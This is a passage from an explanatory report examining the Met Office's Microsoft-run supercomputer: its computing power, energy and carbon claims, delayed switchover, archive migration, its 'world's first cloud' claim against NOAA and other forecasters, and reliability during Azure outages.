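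| Japan Meteorological Agency | 2 | 15.6 | 31.1 |
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 2 | 11.8 | 23.6 |

The Met Office has the most total computing power of the four, which supports its 2021 promise of the world's most powerful weather and climate supercomputer. However, it leads South Korea by less than a fifth, and each Korean machine is about 70 per cent more powerful than one of the Met Office's. Some of these services may have other machines on the list.

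Measured by peak speed, the claim that the Met Office's system is twice as powerful as any other in the UK was out of date before live forecasts switched to it in May 2025. Its four machines together do have more than twice the peak of ARCHER2, the national research machine in Edinburgh, which reaches 25.8 petaflops. But TOP500 lists Dawn, a Cambridge machine that joined the list in November 2023, with a peak of about 54 petaflops, nearly as much as the Met Office's total. It lists Isambard-AI in Bristol, which ranked 11th in the world in June 2025, with a peak of 279 petaflops. Dawn and Isambard-AI both use GPUs, so neither would necessarily be better for the Met Office's present software.

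### Electricity and carbon

The three old Crays used 5.2 to 5.5 megawatts, according to Lawrence. His other presentation lists the site's power supply and ageing mechanical and electrical equipment among the Met Office's problems in Exeter, so a much larger machine there would probably have needed expensive building work.

There seems to be no published figure for the new system's electricity use. South Korea's two weather machines give a rough idea, since their Intel processors are about as old as its third-generation EPYCs. Each uses 3.3 megawatts for a peak of 25.5 petaflops. At the same efficiency, the Met Office's 60 petaflops would need about 7.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. NASA's Athena, whose EPYC processors are two generations newer, uses half as much electricity per petaflop as the South Korean machines. The Met Office's machines are unlikely to be as efficient as Athena unless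 Microsoft has replaced many of the original processors.

If the Korean comparison is about right, the Met Office's computing now uses around 45 per cent more electricity than before, even though each petaflop takes only a third as much.

In theory, GPUs would be much more energy-efficient. Helios, a Polish machine with GPUs, has a peak of 30 petaflops and uses 0.3 megawatts. Per petaflop, it uses about a twelfth as much electricity as the Korean machines. In the Met Office's *AI factories for a climate ready world*, a speaker praises GPUs' performance for the power they use but adds that scientific code "hasn't fully caught up yet".

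Microsoft and the Met Office promised in 2021 that the supercomputer would run entirely on renewable energy and save 7,415 tonnes of carbon dioxide in its first year. Companies usually back such a promise by buying as much renewable electricity over a year as they use. The machines still draw on the ordinary grid, including on windless nights when gas power stations supply much of the electricity.

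Neither Microsoft nor the Met Office explained what the 7,415-tonne carbon dioxide saving was measured against. At 5.35 megawatts, the old Crays would have used about 47,000 megawatt-hours in a year. Dividing the saving by this gives 158 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a little below the British electricity average of roughly 200 grams at the time. The estimate may therefore be mostly the old machines' emissions, with the new machines' electricity counted as producing none. In that case, most of the saving would come from how Microsoft buys its electricity, and the Met Office could have achieved much of it in Exeter by signing a similar contract.

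The estimate also appears to leave out the emissions from manufacturing four supercomputers, which renewable electricity in the UK does nothing to reduce.

The Met Office now promises a saving of "thousands of tonnes" in the first year but doesn't give the exact number. In slides from 2021, Lawrence promised annual public reports on the contract's social value, which includes cutting carbon. The new system completed its first year of live forecasting in May 2026, so Microsoft should now have the meter readings to replace the estimate with a measured figure.

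## How were live forecasting and the data archive moved?

Microsoft expected the new supercomputer to start work in July 2022. It took over the UK's forecasts in May 2025, 34 months late, and the new archive for its output followed in August 2026.

### Why was it so late?

The Met Office (2021) first mentioned possible problems from the worldwide shortage of computer chips in the summary of its July 2021 board meeting, less than four months after signing the contract. By September 2022 BEIS expected the first machine in 2023–24, and blamed the delay on the pandemic's effect on chip factories in Asia. In the BBC's *UK weather forecast more accurate with Met Office supercomputer*, Charles Ewen similarly attributed most of the delay to Covid and its effect on the supply of silicon.

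Chips explain only part of the delay. In November 2022 the Met Office (2022) reported that the factory tests were complete, that one main section of the machine was in the UK and that a second was on its way. Live forecasting did not start for another two and a half years. The following March, the Met Office (2023) wrote of "delays emanating from the supplier", and in May the Met Office (2023) was still "grappling with the rectification plans", Microsoft's proposals for fixing the problems. The Met Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022/23* (2023), published that July, gave a new date of between autumn 2023 and spring 2024.

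By November 2023 physical construction was going well, and the worst problems were in the software. A supercomputer needs several layers of software between the hardware and the forecasting programs to allocate processors, pass messages across the network and store files. According to the Met Office (2023), engineers were still stabilising these layers and had to finish before anyone could test the whole system. Those tests had been delayed again, and Microsoft's software for the new archive was also late.

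The chip shortage therefore explains the missed date in 2022 much better than the one in 2024. It may have contributed indirectly to the later delays, since engineers can't finish testing a machine until all its parts have arrived. In the Met Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024), Penny Endersby wrote that Microsoft's first machine was built and that "we are nearly there!", but the switch took another ten months.

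### Keeping the old machines going

In September 2019 the Met Office (2019) extended support for its old Crays to September 2022, which turned out to be only two months after Microsoft's planned start. The Crays had to run about two and a half years longer than that. In November 2023 managers were working on another extension and told the board that the old machines were holding up well.

Their cooling equipment was in worse condition. The Met Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) describes the computers' air-conditioning units and chillers as near the end of their lives. Despite regular maintenance, some had failed unexpectedly and leaked refrigerant gas. The leaks in 2023–24 had the same warming effect as 182 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

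The delay also left the Met Office paying for the Crays' electricity when prices were high. Microsoft would have been paying for the power if its machine had arrived on time. The Met Office's energy bill for Exeter and its frontline sites rose from £8.0 million in 2021–22 to £13.4 million in 2024–25, although it used slightly less electricity. If the Crays used about 47,000 megawatt-hours a year, they accounted for more than four-fifths of the electricity used at these sites, or roughly £11 million of the 2024–25 bill.

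In September 2023 the Met Office (2023) told its board that forecast accuracy would become harder to maintain because it had paused upgrades to its models while it prepared for the move. Its global ensemble had beaten a target of 1 per cent improvement over three years on all 12 measures in 2022–23, but beat it on only eight in 2023–24. The pause is a plausible reason for the drop, but such scores also vary with the weather. During the pause, the Met Office concentrated on improving its post-processing, the corrections and blending it applies to the models' results.

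### Moving the forecasts

The Met Office first had to port its programs, which means adapting them to run properly on a different computer. It began on a small development machine in Exeter, which was fully working by November 2022, while Microsoft was still assembling the main supercomputer. About 40 scientists and software engineers had also spent three years rewriting the software that processes observations, partly to make better use of the new machines.

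A forecast depends on thousands of separate jobs, many of which have to wait for others to finish. Scientists began testing the new supercomputer in December 2024, and according to the Met Office's 2024–25 annual report, staff were running more than 200,000 jobs a day on it. By then, the weather model was running routinely, but the Met Office was still porting the climate model.

The next problem was to check that the new machine gave the right answers. An exact match with the old machine's forecasts was not a reliable test, because a correct program can give slightly different results on different computers. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the answer. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1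 gives 0.6. New processors, and the software that translates programs into their instructions, can change that order.

The difference is tiny, but the atmosphere is chaotic. Rounding alone can eventually make two forecasts that start from the same observations put a storm in different places, even if neither computer has made a mistake. Testers can instead check whether the difference is about as large as the one caused by slightly changing the starting state on a single machine. They can also compare many forecasts with the actual weather to see whether one machine is consistently worse. For a climate simulation, they need to compare averages over decades, since a small error in how the program handles heat or moisture might not show up in a week. The Met Office does not seem to have published the standards it required the new machine to meet.

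After this, the Met Office ran the old and new supercomputers in parallel for more than a month. Both produced forecasts, but the old one remained the operational system, so a failure on the new one need not have reached the public. At the usual rate, a month gives about 720 UK runs and 120 global ones, which is a good test of whether the new machine can meet its deadlines day after day. The parallel run also gave the new system time to build up its own sequence of forecasts, each of which provides the background for the next.

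The parallel run took place in the spring, so it could not show how the system would perform in a severe winter storm. The Met Office could test this separately by re-running old storms, but that would not recreate all the pressure of a real emergency, when forecasters and customers all want results at once.

According to Microsoft's account of the handover, which the Met Office republished in May 2025, about two dozen people, mostly computer operators, gathered in a large hall. Someone tapped a key, the old machine stopped processing observations, and the new one officially took over. Endersby compared the move to "changing the engines when you're flying over the Atlantic" and said success at this stage meant nobody could tell the difference.

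### What was left in Exeter?

The Met Office had switched off the old supercomputer by 20 May 2025, according to MKFM's *How longer term weather forecasts could become more accurate*. The Cray system it bought in 2014 weighed 140 tonnes, according to Computer Weekly. There seems to be no public account of where it went. The Met Office's general policy is to wipe equipment that holds data, then refurbish it for re-use or, if nobody can re-use it, take it apart for recycling.

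The Met Office could not empty the computer halls in Exeter because it still needed its old archive and had installed the development machine there.

### Moving the archive

Climate scientists use MASS, the Managed Archive Storage System, to study old simulations, and weather researchers use it to find out why a past forecast went wrong.

The old version of the archive kept most of its data on magnetic tape. Tape is cheap and uses no electricity on the shelf, but before anyone can read a file, a robot has to fetch the right cartridge and a drive has to wind the tape to the right place. The Met Office's *MASS Oracle Support* (2025) covers the tape libraries and drives, which came from Oracle. IBM's High Performance Storage System (HPSS) software managed the tapes, according to the Met Office's *MASS HPSS Support* (2025).

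Microsoft was supposed to replace all this under the same contract. When its archive software fell behind in 2023, the Met Office considered splitting the first generation into two phases, 1a and 1b, so that the delay would hold up only part of the project. The board heard that the new archive had to be ready before the Met Office could use the full sixfold increase in computing capacity. This makes sense, because the results of the extra simulations would need to be stored.

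The Met Office seems to have done something like this, because it described the May 2025 switch as the "first phase" of the new supercomputer. The archive may therefore be the reason the word "completes" appears in the November 2026 announcement. The archive went into service only three months before that, and without it the Met Office may not have been able to use everything it was paying for.

Until then, the old archive had to serve the new supercomputer. In October 2025, five months after the switch, the Met Office still called it the "sole long-term archive" for its operational and research data. Microsoft's data centres presumably had to send each day's results back to the tapes in Exeter. The Met Office agreed to pay Oracle about £509,000 for seven months of support and IBM about £474,000 for six, both before VAT. Together, the two contracts cost around £150,000 a month, which would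 come to about £2.3 million over the 15 months between the two switches if the price was similar throughout.

Both support contracts were due to end on 30 June 2026, although the description of Oracle's gives 30 July. NCAS announced the new archive on 10 August. The Met Office may have extended the support again, gone without it for a few weeks, or started using the new archive before the announcement.

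### How do you move 360 petabytes?

The Met Office copied the old data over a network instead of sending tapes or disks by road. It called this the world's biggest ever "over the wire" transfer of data from tape to the cloud. The transfer was under way by November 2022. In its 2023–24 annual report, the Met Office gave the total as 320 pebibytes (about 360 petabytes) in more than 1.5 billion files. The average file was therefore about 240 megabytes.

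Copying this much data takes years on most connections. Running nonstop, a line carrying 10 gigabits a second, far faster than a home connection, would need just over nine years. A line ten times as fast would need 11 months. The archive was also growing during the move. If the Met Office added 200 terabytes a day, it needed more than 18 gigabits a second just to keep up. Reading the tapes could also have slowed the transfer, since each tape drive can read only one cartridge at a time.

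In May 2025 Endersby said that the Met Office's past research and weather data was in Azure. Researchers could not use the new archive as their main one for another 15 months, because the Met Office also needed software that would let people find files, add new ones and control who could see them.

### What changed for researchers?

University scientists mostly reach MASS through Monsoon, a supercomputing service run by the Met Office, or JASMIN, a national centre for analysing environmental data. They use a set of typed commands called MOOSE to search the archive and copy files from it. JASMIN's *New MOOSE and MASS* lists the changes.

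Researchers used to have a separate account for each system, and each gave them access to different data. They now have a single account with the same access everywhere, although JASMIN users still can't add files to the archive. To log in, they type a command and enter a code in a web browser, instead of using a file saved on the computer. This is probably more secure, but it could be awkward for anyone whose programs fetch data automatically overnight, depending on how long each login lasts.

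Some less common commands have gone, along with options for compressing files during a transfer or changing their format. Other commands work differently, such as one of the main commands for retrieving data, which now fails if two files would have the same name. The archive also uses a different type of checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that shows whether a copy is accurate. Researchers may have to rewrite programs that depended on the old behaviour, but they can also search for files by name more flexibly.

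A few researchers may have lost access to data they were using from outside their own projects, which an access rule had allowed them to read. JASMIN warns that some such cases are likely despite efforts to prevent them, and tells researchers to contact the Met Office. The data should still be in the archive.

### How long before it is full?

The new archive can hold nearly four exabytes (4,000 petabytes), according to MSPoweruser's *More detail on Met Office's new £1.2bn Microsoft supercomputer*. In 2021, the Met Office's data was projected to grow from about 200 terabytes a day to five times as much, and later by another two and a half times, presumably with the second generation of supercomputer.

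The fivefold increase would bring the total to one petabyte a day. The four-exabyte archive started with 360 petabytes of old data, so the remaining space would fill in about ten years at that rate, or about four years at 2.5 petabytes a day.

In practice, the Met Office would move from adding one petabyte a day to adding 2.5. If it had started at the lower rate in mid-2025 and moved to the higher one at the start of 2028, the archive would be full around the end of 2030, about a year and a half before the programme's planned end in July 2032. The Met Office could delete old files, compress them or buy more space.

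There is little sign so far that the archive will fill that quickly. At the time of the switch, Ewen said operational forecasting produced 200 to 300 terabytes of data a day, close to the 2021 starting point. That figure may leave out research data, and the Met Office had not yet upgraded its models to use the new machine's extra power. If the total stayed at 300 terabytes a day, the archive would have room for more than 30 years of data.

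## Is it a cloud system, and is it the world's first?

The Met Office claims to have the world's first fully managed cloud supercomputing service for weather and climate science, and says that the service is in operational use. The claim has five conditions, and each rules out some possible rivals:

- "Cloud" rules out weather services that run a supercomputer in their own buildings, as the Met Office did until 2025.
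- "Fully managed" rules out forecasters that rent computers from a cloud company but set up and look after the system themselves.
- "Supercomputing" rules out smaller jobs, such as a forecast for one region on a few hundred rented cores.
- "For weather and climate science" rules out the huge machines that cloud companies have built for artificial intelligence, and probably research machines that forecasters share with other scientists.
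- "In operational use" rules out experiments, and systems that have yet to take over live forecasting.

Almost any new system is the first of its kind if it is described narrowly enough, so it matters which of these conditions the "world's first" claim depends on.

People who worked on the project have also made broader claims. In Computer Weekly's *Met Office 'supercomputing as a service' one year old*, Charles Ewen called the system "the only truly cloud-integrated scientific supercomputer", but added that this was his own assessment. In the Met Office's *Cloud collaboration powering real-time weather intelligence*, Erin Chapple of Microsoft said of a supercomputer "of this class and scale" that "nobody has done this before". This is wrong if Chapple meant any supercomputer in the cloud, because Microsoft's own Eagle, an Azure machine with GPUs, had reached 561 petaflops on Linpack by November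 2023, more than nine times the Met Office's theoretical peak. Chapple may have meant only CPU machines for science.

### How much of it is cloud?

In 2022 Microsoft said that the Met Office's machines would be in data centres "designed and optimized for these supercomputers, rather than generic cloud hosting", according to DCD's *UK's Met Office looks to sell science park including data center*. The forecasts therefore run on four Crays in halls that Microsoft prepared for them. Microsoft reserves the machines for the Met Office, so other customers cannot rent time on them through Azure's website.

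The Met Office was at first unsure what to call the service. Richard Lawrence wrote on the last slide of a 2021 talk that cloud was forecast for the Met Office's supercomputing, "but quite how cloudy remains unclear". In the same slides, he wrote that Microsoft would build the archive in Azure and that the cluster for reading and writing data would be "cloud native", but he described the service as a whole only as "wired into" Azure.

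The most widely used definition of cloud computing, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2011, lists five features. Customers can get computing when they want it, without asking anyone at the provider. They reach it over a network. The provider serves many users from one pool of machines, can quickly give each user more or less capacity, and measures how much they use. The definition also allows for a "private cloud", which serves a single organisation and may be owned by another company. Dedicated hardware can therefore count as cloud, but it should still have the five features.

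The four Crays have some features of a cloud system. The Met Office reaches the machines over a network, and its forecasters and climate scientists share them as a pool of sorts. But the number of cores is fixed until Microsoft installs more, so the system can't grow for a storm and shrink afterwards. The Met Office also pays for the service to be available, however many hours it uses.

Ewen's phrase "cloud-integrated" is more accurate than "cloud", because much of the Met Office's gain comes from the systems around the Crays. One example is telemetry, the automatic measurements that show what each piece of equipment is doing. Ewen told ITPro that Azure's monitoring and automation were better than anything the Met Office had managed on its own premises, and that staff now find and fix problems faster. There seem to be no published before-and-after figures.

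Microsoft can add storage as the archive grows. According to Lawrence's slides, it will reach about 1.5 exabytes by 2027 and about four by 2032.

The Met Office can also get extra computing, but not in the way a typical cloud customer does. Capacity for research projects comes "on a case-by-case basis", according to its page about the supercomputer, so it seems somebody has to approve each request. The extra machines would presumably be Azure's ordinary HB-series computers, because Microsoft can't quickly add part of a Cray. There would be plenty of demand, since the Met Office, according to Ewen, always has more science to do than computing power to do it with.

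The Met Office also has to wait longer for new processors than a public cloud customer, who can usually move to a newer type of machine soon after the provider offers it. Its big upgrade is the second generation, which HPCwire expected between 2027 and 2030. A public cloud provider can also replace a broken computer from a large pool of similar ones, whereas the Met Office mostly relies on its own four machines. Lawrence said at a conference in 2021 that the Met Office wanted four so that staff could update one, or move the forecasts off a faulty one, while the others kept working.

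### Why reserve machines at all?

The main advantage of public cloud is that customers can stop paying when they stop using it. This is worth little to an organisation that is nearly always using its computers.

Suppose, using invented prices, that a reserved machine costs £1 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, and that renting the same machine on demand costs £2.50 for each hour of use. Reserving is cheaper for anyone who needs the machine more than 40 per cent of the time. The Met Office's old Crays were in use perhaps 85 per cent of the time, and renting a machine that busy on demand would cost an average of about £2.13 an hour, more than twice the reserved price. A research team that needed an extra machine for one month a year would pay an average of only 21p an hour on demand. With prices like these, it makes sense to reserve machines for the daily forecasts and rent more for occasional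 projects. Microsoft's 2021 description of its offer, a "blend of dedicated and public cloud services", fits this arrangement well.

According to Computer Weekly, the Met Office and Microsoft say that the delay in sending data from the Met Office's headquarters to the new, remote machines is similar to the delay with the old ones. A slightly longer delay would matter little, because the constant exchanges between cores stay inside the machine and only the observations going in and the results coming out travel further.

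After the first year, the Met Office wrote that it had been running a national supercomputing system "entirely in the cloud". This is true in the sense that a cloud company runs everything in its own data centres. But the forecasts run on a conventional supercomputer, similar in design to one the Met Office could have bought and installed in Exeter.

### The US had a managed service first

The closest rival to the Met Office's system is a pair of supercomputers used by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which moved its forecasts to them on 28 June 2022, almost three years before the Met Office's switch. A contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, owns and operates both. It must maintain them and provide everything they need, including staff and buildings (NOAA, 2022). At a press briefing on the day of NOAA's move, the director of the National Weather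 Service, which is part of NOAA, called this a "total Managed Service Contract" (NOAA, 2022, transcript).

NOAA's service is very similar to what the Met Office bought. Both use HPE Cray machines in the supplier's data centres, and both contracts run for about ten years (eight plus an optional two in NOAA's case), with an upgrade planned after about five. GDIT used the same sales language in *NOAA Awards General Dynamics High-Performance Computing Contract* (2020), promising supercomputing "as-a-service" for up to $505 million. It published the announcement on 21 February, four days after the Met Office got its funding and issued its tender.

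GDIT's two machines are identical. One produces the forecasts, while the other serves as a backup and is mostly free for development work. They are in Virginia and Arizona, on separate power grids, and GDIT promised that forecasting could move from one to the other within minutes. An upgrade later raised each machine from about 12 petaflops to 14.5, according to TV Technology's *NOAA Completes Upgrade To Weather and Climate Supercomputer System*. Each is therefore about as powerful as one of the Met Office's four. TOP500's figure of 11.8 petaflops probably predates the upgrade.

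Microsoft provides more than GDIT does, including a far larger archive and the links to Azure. But the Met Office was not the first weather service to hand over the ownership and running of its operational supercomputer, so being "fully managed" does not make its system a world first, although *Numerical Weather Prediction at 60* gives that as the reason. The claim to be the world's first would be false without the word "cloud".

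NOAA does not count GDIT's system as cloud. It described its next move as a transfer from "on-premises hardware" to the cloud, even though the hardware is on GDIT's premises. The Met Office also uses dedicated Crays in a contractor's buildings, in its case Microsoft's, so by the same standard its system would seem to be on-premises too. The best argument for calling it cloud is that Microsoft runs a public cloud and has connected the Met Office's machines to it.

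### NOAA's move to Google

On 27 July 2026 NOAA announced that it would move its operational forecasts from GDIT's two machines to Google's public cloud. It will first set up the computing and then move the models one at a time. The main global model and its ensemble are among those due to move by early 2027, and NOAA plans to finish by December 2027.

NOAA's forecasts will run on virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software. The provider divides up or assigns its physical computers so that each customer gets what looks like a separate machine, which makes it easy to hand out capacity and take it back. Virtual machines used to suit weather models badly because the cores running a model have to exchange data often. According to *Modernizing the skies* (Mitchell, 2026), NOAA will mainly use Google's H4D virtual machines, which have fast connections intended for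 this kind of work. Mitchell is a Google vice president and gives no test results for NOAA's models.

H4D machines use fifth-generation EPYC processors, two generations newer than those Microsoft specified for the Met Office in 2021. NOAA cites access to the latest chips as one reason for moving. It also expects to update its models faster, to have fewer and shorter outages, and to add computing power instantly when needed, such as in tropical storm season.

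The last of these depends on Google having enough suitable machines free at the time, because a weather service can't put off a hurricane forecast until other customers finish using them. NOAA could reserve the extra machines in advance, but it would then pay for some of them while they were idle. Reserving more capacity would also make its system more like the Met Office's.

NOAA announced this more than a year after the Met Office's switch, so it does not contradict the Met Office's claim to be first. NOAA expects only to be "one of the first" operational forecasting centres to move to a commercial cloud, and Google (2026) similarly calls it "one of the first major global weather centers" to move directly to the public cloud. Google had good reason to call NOAA the first if it could, so it may have had the Met Office or another forecaster in mind, but neither Google nor NOAA names any others.

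It is less clear whether NOAA's new system will be fully managed. Google is the "primary provider" of the infrastructure, but neither NOAA nor Google says who will manage the software between Google's machines and NOAA's models, or whether GDIT will have a role.

NOAA was free to change direction partly because of how it wrote GDIT's contract. Officials at the 2022 briefing said earlier contracts had made bidders guarantee prices and performance ten years ahead. This time, NOAA asked them to bid only for the first stage. The contract's initial eight years end in about February 2028, two months after the move to Google should be complete. The Met Office, by contrast, agreed a price for both generations of machine at the start, which makes its costs more certain but makes it harder to switch to something better halfway through.

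### Switzerland and the private forecasters

MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, is harder to classify. Since 2024 it has run its forecasts on Alps, a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. The centre, part of the university ETH Zurich, owns and operates Alps and uses software to divide it into "virtual clusters". Each cluster is set up for a different group of users, and MeteoSwiss has its own.

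This borrows a good deal from cloud computing, and in some ways Alps is more like a cloud than the Met Office's Crays are, since the centre can change how much of the machine each group gets. But Alps is a public research machine shared by scientists in many fields, not part of a commercial cloud. The Met Office can reasonably exclude it because it is not specifically for weather and climate science. If that condition is dropped and Alps counts as a cloud, MeteoSwiss was about a year ahead of the Met Office.

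Private companies were forecasting on the public cloud even earlier. By 2020 the American satellite company Maxar was running NOAA's global model on computers rented from Amazon and selling the results. Maxar's staff built and ran the system, so it was not a fully managed service. It was also much smaller than a national weather service's system, which has to run several models and ensembles and leave room for research. But Maxar was meeting the deadlines of global forecasting on rented machines about five years before the Met Office's switch.

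### Why ECMWF keeps its own supercomputer

Member countries jointly fund the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and their weather services use its global forecasts. Unlike the Met Office, ECMWF chose to run its own supercomputer, in Bologna, with a separate cloud service in the same data centre. *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Modigliani, Palkovič, Kitchen and colleagues, 2026) gives its reasons.

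The supercomputer must run forecasts several times a day on a strict schedule, with enough spare capacity to deal with faults, repeat an urgent run or introduce a more complex model. Between forecasts, researchers use it to develop and test new ones. A quarter of its capacity goes to ECMWF's member and partner countries, some of which could not easily build anything similar.

The cloud service is for people who want to use the results. A year of forecasts can be too large to download conveniently, so the European Weather Cloud, which ECMWF runs with the satellite agency EUMETSAT, lets researchers and weather services run their programs where the data is stored. Their computing needs vary over time, and an hour's delay is usually only an annoyance.

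Michael Hawkins, who leads ECMWF's supercomputing and cloud systems, argues that forecasting can't depend on "a best-effort resource", meaning one the provider supplies only when it has capacity. This is a good argument against running forecasts on whatever a public cloud has spare, but a much weaker one against the Met Office's arrangement, because Microsoft has reserved the machines and the Met Office pays for them to be available.

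Hawkins's other reason, which applies to both, is that he wants such an important capability to stay under "trusted European governance". No contract with an American company can fully provide that. ECMWF is also defending its own spending, and it gives no costs to compare with the cost of renting.

In practice, the Met Office and ECMWF have designed similar systems. Each uses a fixed supercomputer for the forecasts and a more flexible cloud for other work. The biggest difference is that ECMWF runs its own supercomputer, while the Met Office pays Microsoft to run one for it.

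### How far does the claim hold?

The table compares these systems on each of the Met Office's conditions.

| System | Cloud? | Fully managed? | Supercomputer? | For weather and climate? | In operational use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office with Microsoft | Dedicated machines linked to a public cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since May 2025 |
| NOAA with GDIT | No, according to NOAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since June 2022 |
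| NOAA with Google | Public cloud | Unclear | Yes, using virtual machines | Yes | Move due to finish by December 2027 |
| MeteoSwiss on Alps | Uses cloud methods, but not a commercial cloud | Yes, by a public research centre | Yes | Shared with other sciences | Since 2024 |
| Maxar on Amazon | Public cloud | No | Debatable | Yes | By 2020 |
| ECMWF | No, but has a separate cloud for users | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

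The Met Office's system is the only one that meets all five conditions, if "cloud" includes dedicated machines that a cloud company owns, runs and connects to its other services. On that reading, the claim is probably true, though a smaller weather service could have done something similar without much publicity.

The claim to be the world's first is false under other common meanings of "cloud". If the word means capacity that a customer can quickly increase or reduce, the four Crays don't qualify. NOAA is likely to have such a system for a whole national weather service before the Met Office does. If it means only a supercomputer that somebody else owns and runs, NOAA had one in 2022.

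The Met Office could avoid the problem by claiming to be the first national weather service to run its forecasts on a dedicated supercomputer in a commercial cloud. This is less impressive than "world's first fully managed cloud supercomputing service", but it describes what is new much more accurately.

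## How reliable is the service, and what are the risks of depending on Microsoft?

In May 2026, a year after the switch, the Met Office gave three availability figures for the new service, which ITPro published. Availability is the share of time a system or service is usable, so each figure can be converted into hours lost over a year.

| Measure | Availability | Time lost in a year |
|---|---:|---:|
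| Critical workloads | 100% | none |
| Integrated services | 99.95% | about 4.4 hours |
| Supercomputer | 99.77% | about 20 hours |

Charles Ewen also told reporters that the machine had "three-nines uptime", which means it is available at least 99.9 per cent of the time, with just under nine hours of downtime allowed a year. The supercomputer was down for more than twice that long. His claim is true of the integrated services, which may be what he meant.

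Neither the Met Office nor Microsoft seems to have said publicly who took these measurements. The Met Office pays according to availability, so it has a good reason to check Microsoft's count, but both want the project to look successful. "Critical workload" has no public definition either. It presumably covers the main daily forecasts and the warnings that depend on them, but it is unclear whether a forecast that finished an hour late would count as a failure, or whether planned maintenance counts as downtime.

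The Met Office wrote that availability in the first year "matched or even exceeded" that of its previous systems, without giving figures for those systems. A year is also a short test, because a fault that happens about once a decade has roughly a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the first year.

The 20 hours are more likely to be an average across the four machines, with each one down for about 20 hours, mostly at different times, than a total for times when all four were down at once. The UK model starts a new forecast every hour, so 20 hours without any supercomputer would almost certainly have stopped some critical work, unless the breaks were very short.

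### Why one broken machine need not stop the forecasts

If one of the four machines develops a fault while producing the forecasts, staff can move the work to another one and delay research. Losing one machine would leave about 45 petaflops. Losing one of the two data centres would leave about 30, still twice the power of the old Crays.

Moving a forecast to the second machine takes some time, because that machine needs the latest observations and the previous forecast before it can start. If the first machine fails 50 minutes into a 58-minute global forecast and the second machine has to start again, the forecast will be at least 50 minutes late.

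A simple calculation shows why a second machine helps so much. Suppose there are two machines, each down for 0.23 per cent of the time, and their faults are independent, so that a fault in one makes a fault in the other no more likely. The chance that both are down at a given moment is:

0.0023 × 0.0023 = 0.00000529

If two machines each lost 20 hours a year and their outages were independent, the Met Office would have no machine at all for about 2.8 minutes a year, or about five minutes in every million. With four such machines, the same calculation gives less than a thousandth of a second a year.

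The last figure is unrealistic because some faults stop several machines at once. Suppose that 5 per cent of each machine's downtime, or about an hour a year, comes from faults that stop both. The Met Office would lose that hour, plus about two and a half minutes when separate faults overlapped. The total of 63 minutes is more than 20 times the first estimate. Adding more machines would eliminate the overlaps but would not reduce the shared hour if the same faults stopped the new machines too.

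### What could stop all four?

The machines have the same design and presumably run the same system software, so a bad update could break all of them. Staff can limit this risk by updating one machine at a time, but that doesn't help with a fault in the forecasting program itself. If an unusual observation makes the program crash on one machine, it will probably make it crash on the next one too.

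The machines also depend on outside systems. A network has to carry observations to Microsoft's data centres and bring back the results, and staff and automated programs have to log in. If both data centres use the same login system and it fails, all four machines could be unusable even though they still work. The four also share an archive, according to HPCwire, though a forecast could probably run without it for a while if recent data were stored elsewhere. Neither Microsoft nor the Met Office seems to have published enough about the design to show which of these parts have a backup.

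Both of the Met Office's data centres are in southern England, so a heatwave could also affect both at once, when the public particularly needs forecasts. In one hot week in the summer of 2026, the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge stopped and the chillers failed at a hospital data centre in Portsmouth, more than 100 miles away, according to a company blog post by OpenWeather (2026). Dawn's users lost a week of computing. The US weather service's two machines, in Virginia and Arizona, are much less likely to overheat on the same day.

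The weather is a good example of why the two-machine calculation is too optimistic, although Microsoft built these halls for supercomputers and its cooling may well be better than a hospital's.

### Did Azure's outages affect the Met Office?

Azure had at least two serious failures in the Met Office's first year on the new system, both in October 2025.

On 9 October Microsoft reported that capacity was unavailable across Europe, the Middle East and Africa because some of its infrastructure had failed. *Microsoft Azure outage impact* (2025), a log by the British software company Goodlord, mentions continuing problems in "UK South", Azure's region in southern England. That evening some customers also had trouble opening the websites they use to manage Azure and their logins. *Azure services degraded* (2025), by the American university Missouri S&T, reposts a Microsoft notice saying that this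 second problem did not affect the computers customers were already running, and that programs could still manage them automatically.

The failure on 29 October had wider effects. Azure Front Door, a shared service that delivers websites and other online content, received a faulty configuration. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, the trouble began at 3.45 pm and Microsoft noticed it within 20 minutes, but manual recovery did not start until 6.45 pm and the outage lasted until about midnight. China Daily (2025) reported problems with Heathrow Airport's website and at Vodafone, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Azure Suffers Global Outage* reported that the NatWest and M&S websites went offline for a time.

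There seem to be no reports that either outage affected the Met Office, but the Met Office doesn't seem to have said that it was unaffected. Both outages fell within the year for which it reported 100 per cent availability for critical workloads. The integrated services lost about 4.4 hours in that entire year, and the second outage lasted more than eight hours, so they can't have been completely down for the whole outage unless the Met Office left some of it out of the count.

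This is to be expected, because a weather model can calculate tomorrow's wind without a website delivery service. A fault in that service is more likely to interfere with getting finished forecasts to the public, so the supercomputer's availability is only part of what matters to them.

The Met Office also works with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's largest cloud rival, on its real-time weather services. AWS had a major failure about a week before the second Azure outage. Using two suppliers makes a service more reliable if either can do the whole job. But if a forecast needs Azure to produce it and AWS to deliver it, a failure at either company will stop it. Two services that each work 99.9 per cent of the time, and fail independently, would work at the same time only 99.8 per cent of the time, which doubles the downtime to about 17.5 hours a year. The Met Office has not published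 a detailed list of which forecasts depend on which company.

Weather services that run their own computers have outages too. On 28 June 2026 a power cut in Bologna disrupted several of ECMWF's services, including the one that distributes its forecasts. ECMWF (2026) told users that most were working again the next day. MET Norway (2025), the Norwegian weather service, lost power to one important rack in its computing centre on 30 December. One of its main data servers went down completely for 45 minutes, and many datasets were missing or incomplete until staff restored them. These cases show that the Met Office would not have avoided outages by staying in Exeter, where its cooling equipment was already failing, but they don't show whether owning or renting is more reliable.

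### What does it lose by handing over the work?

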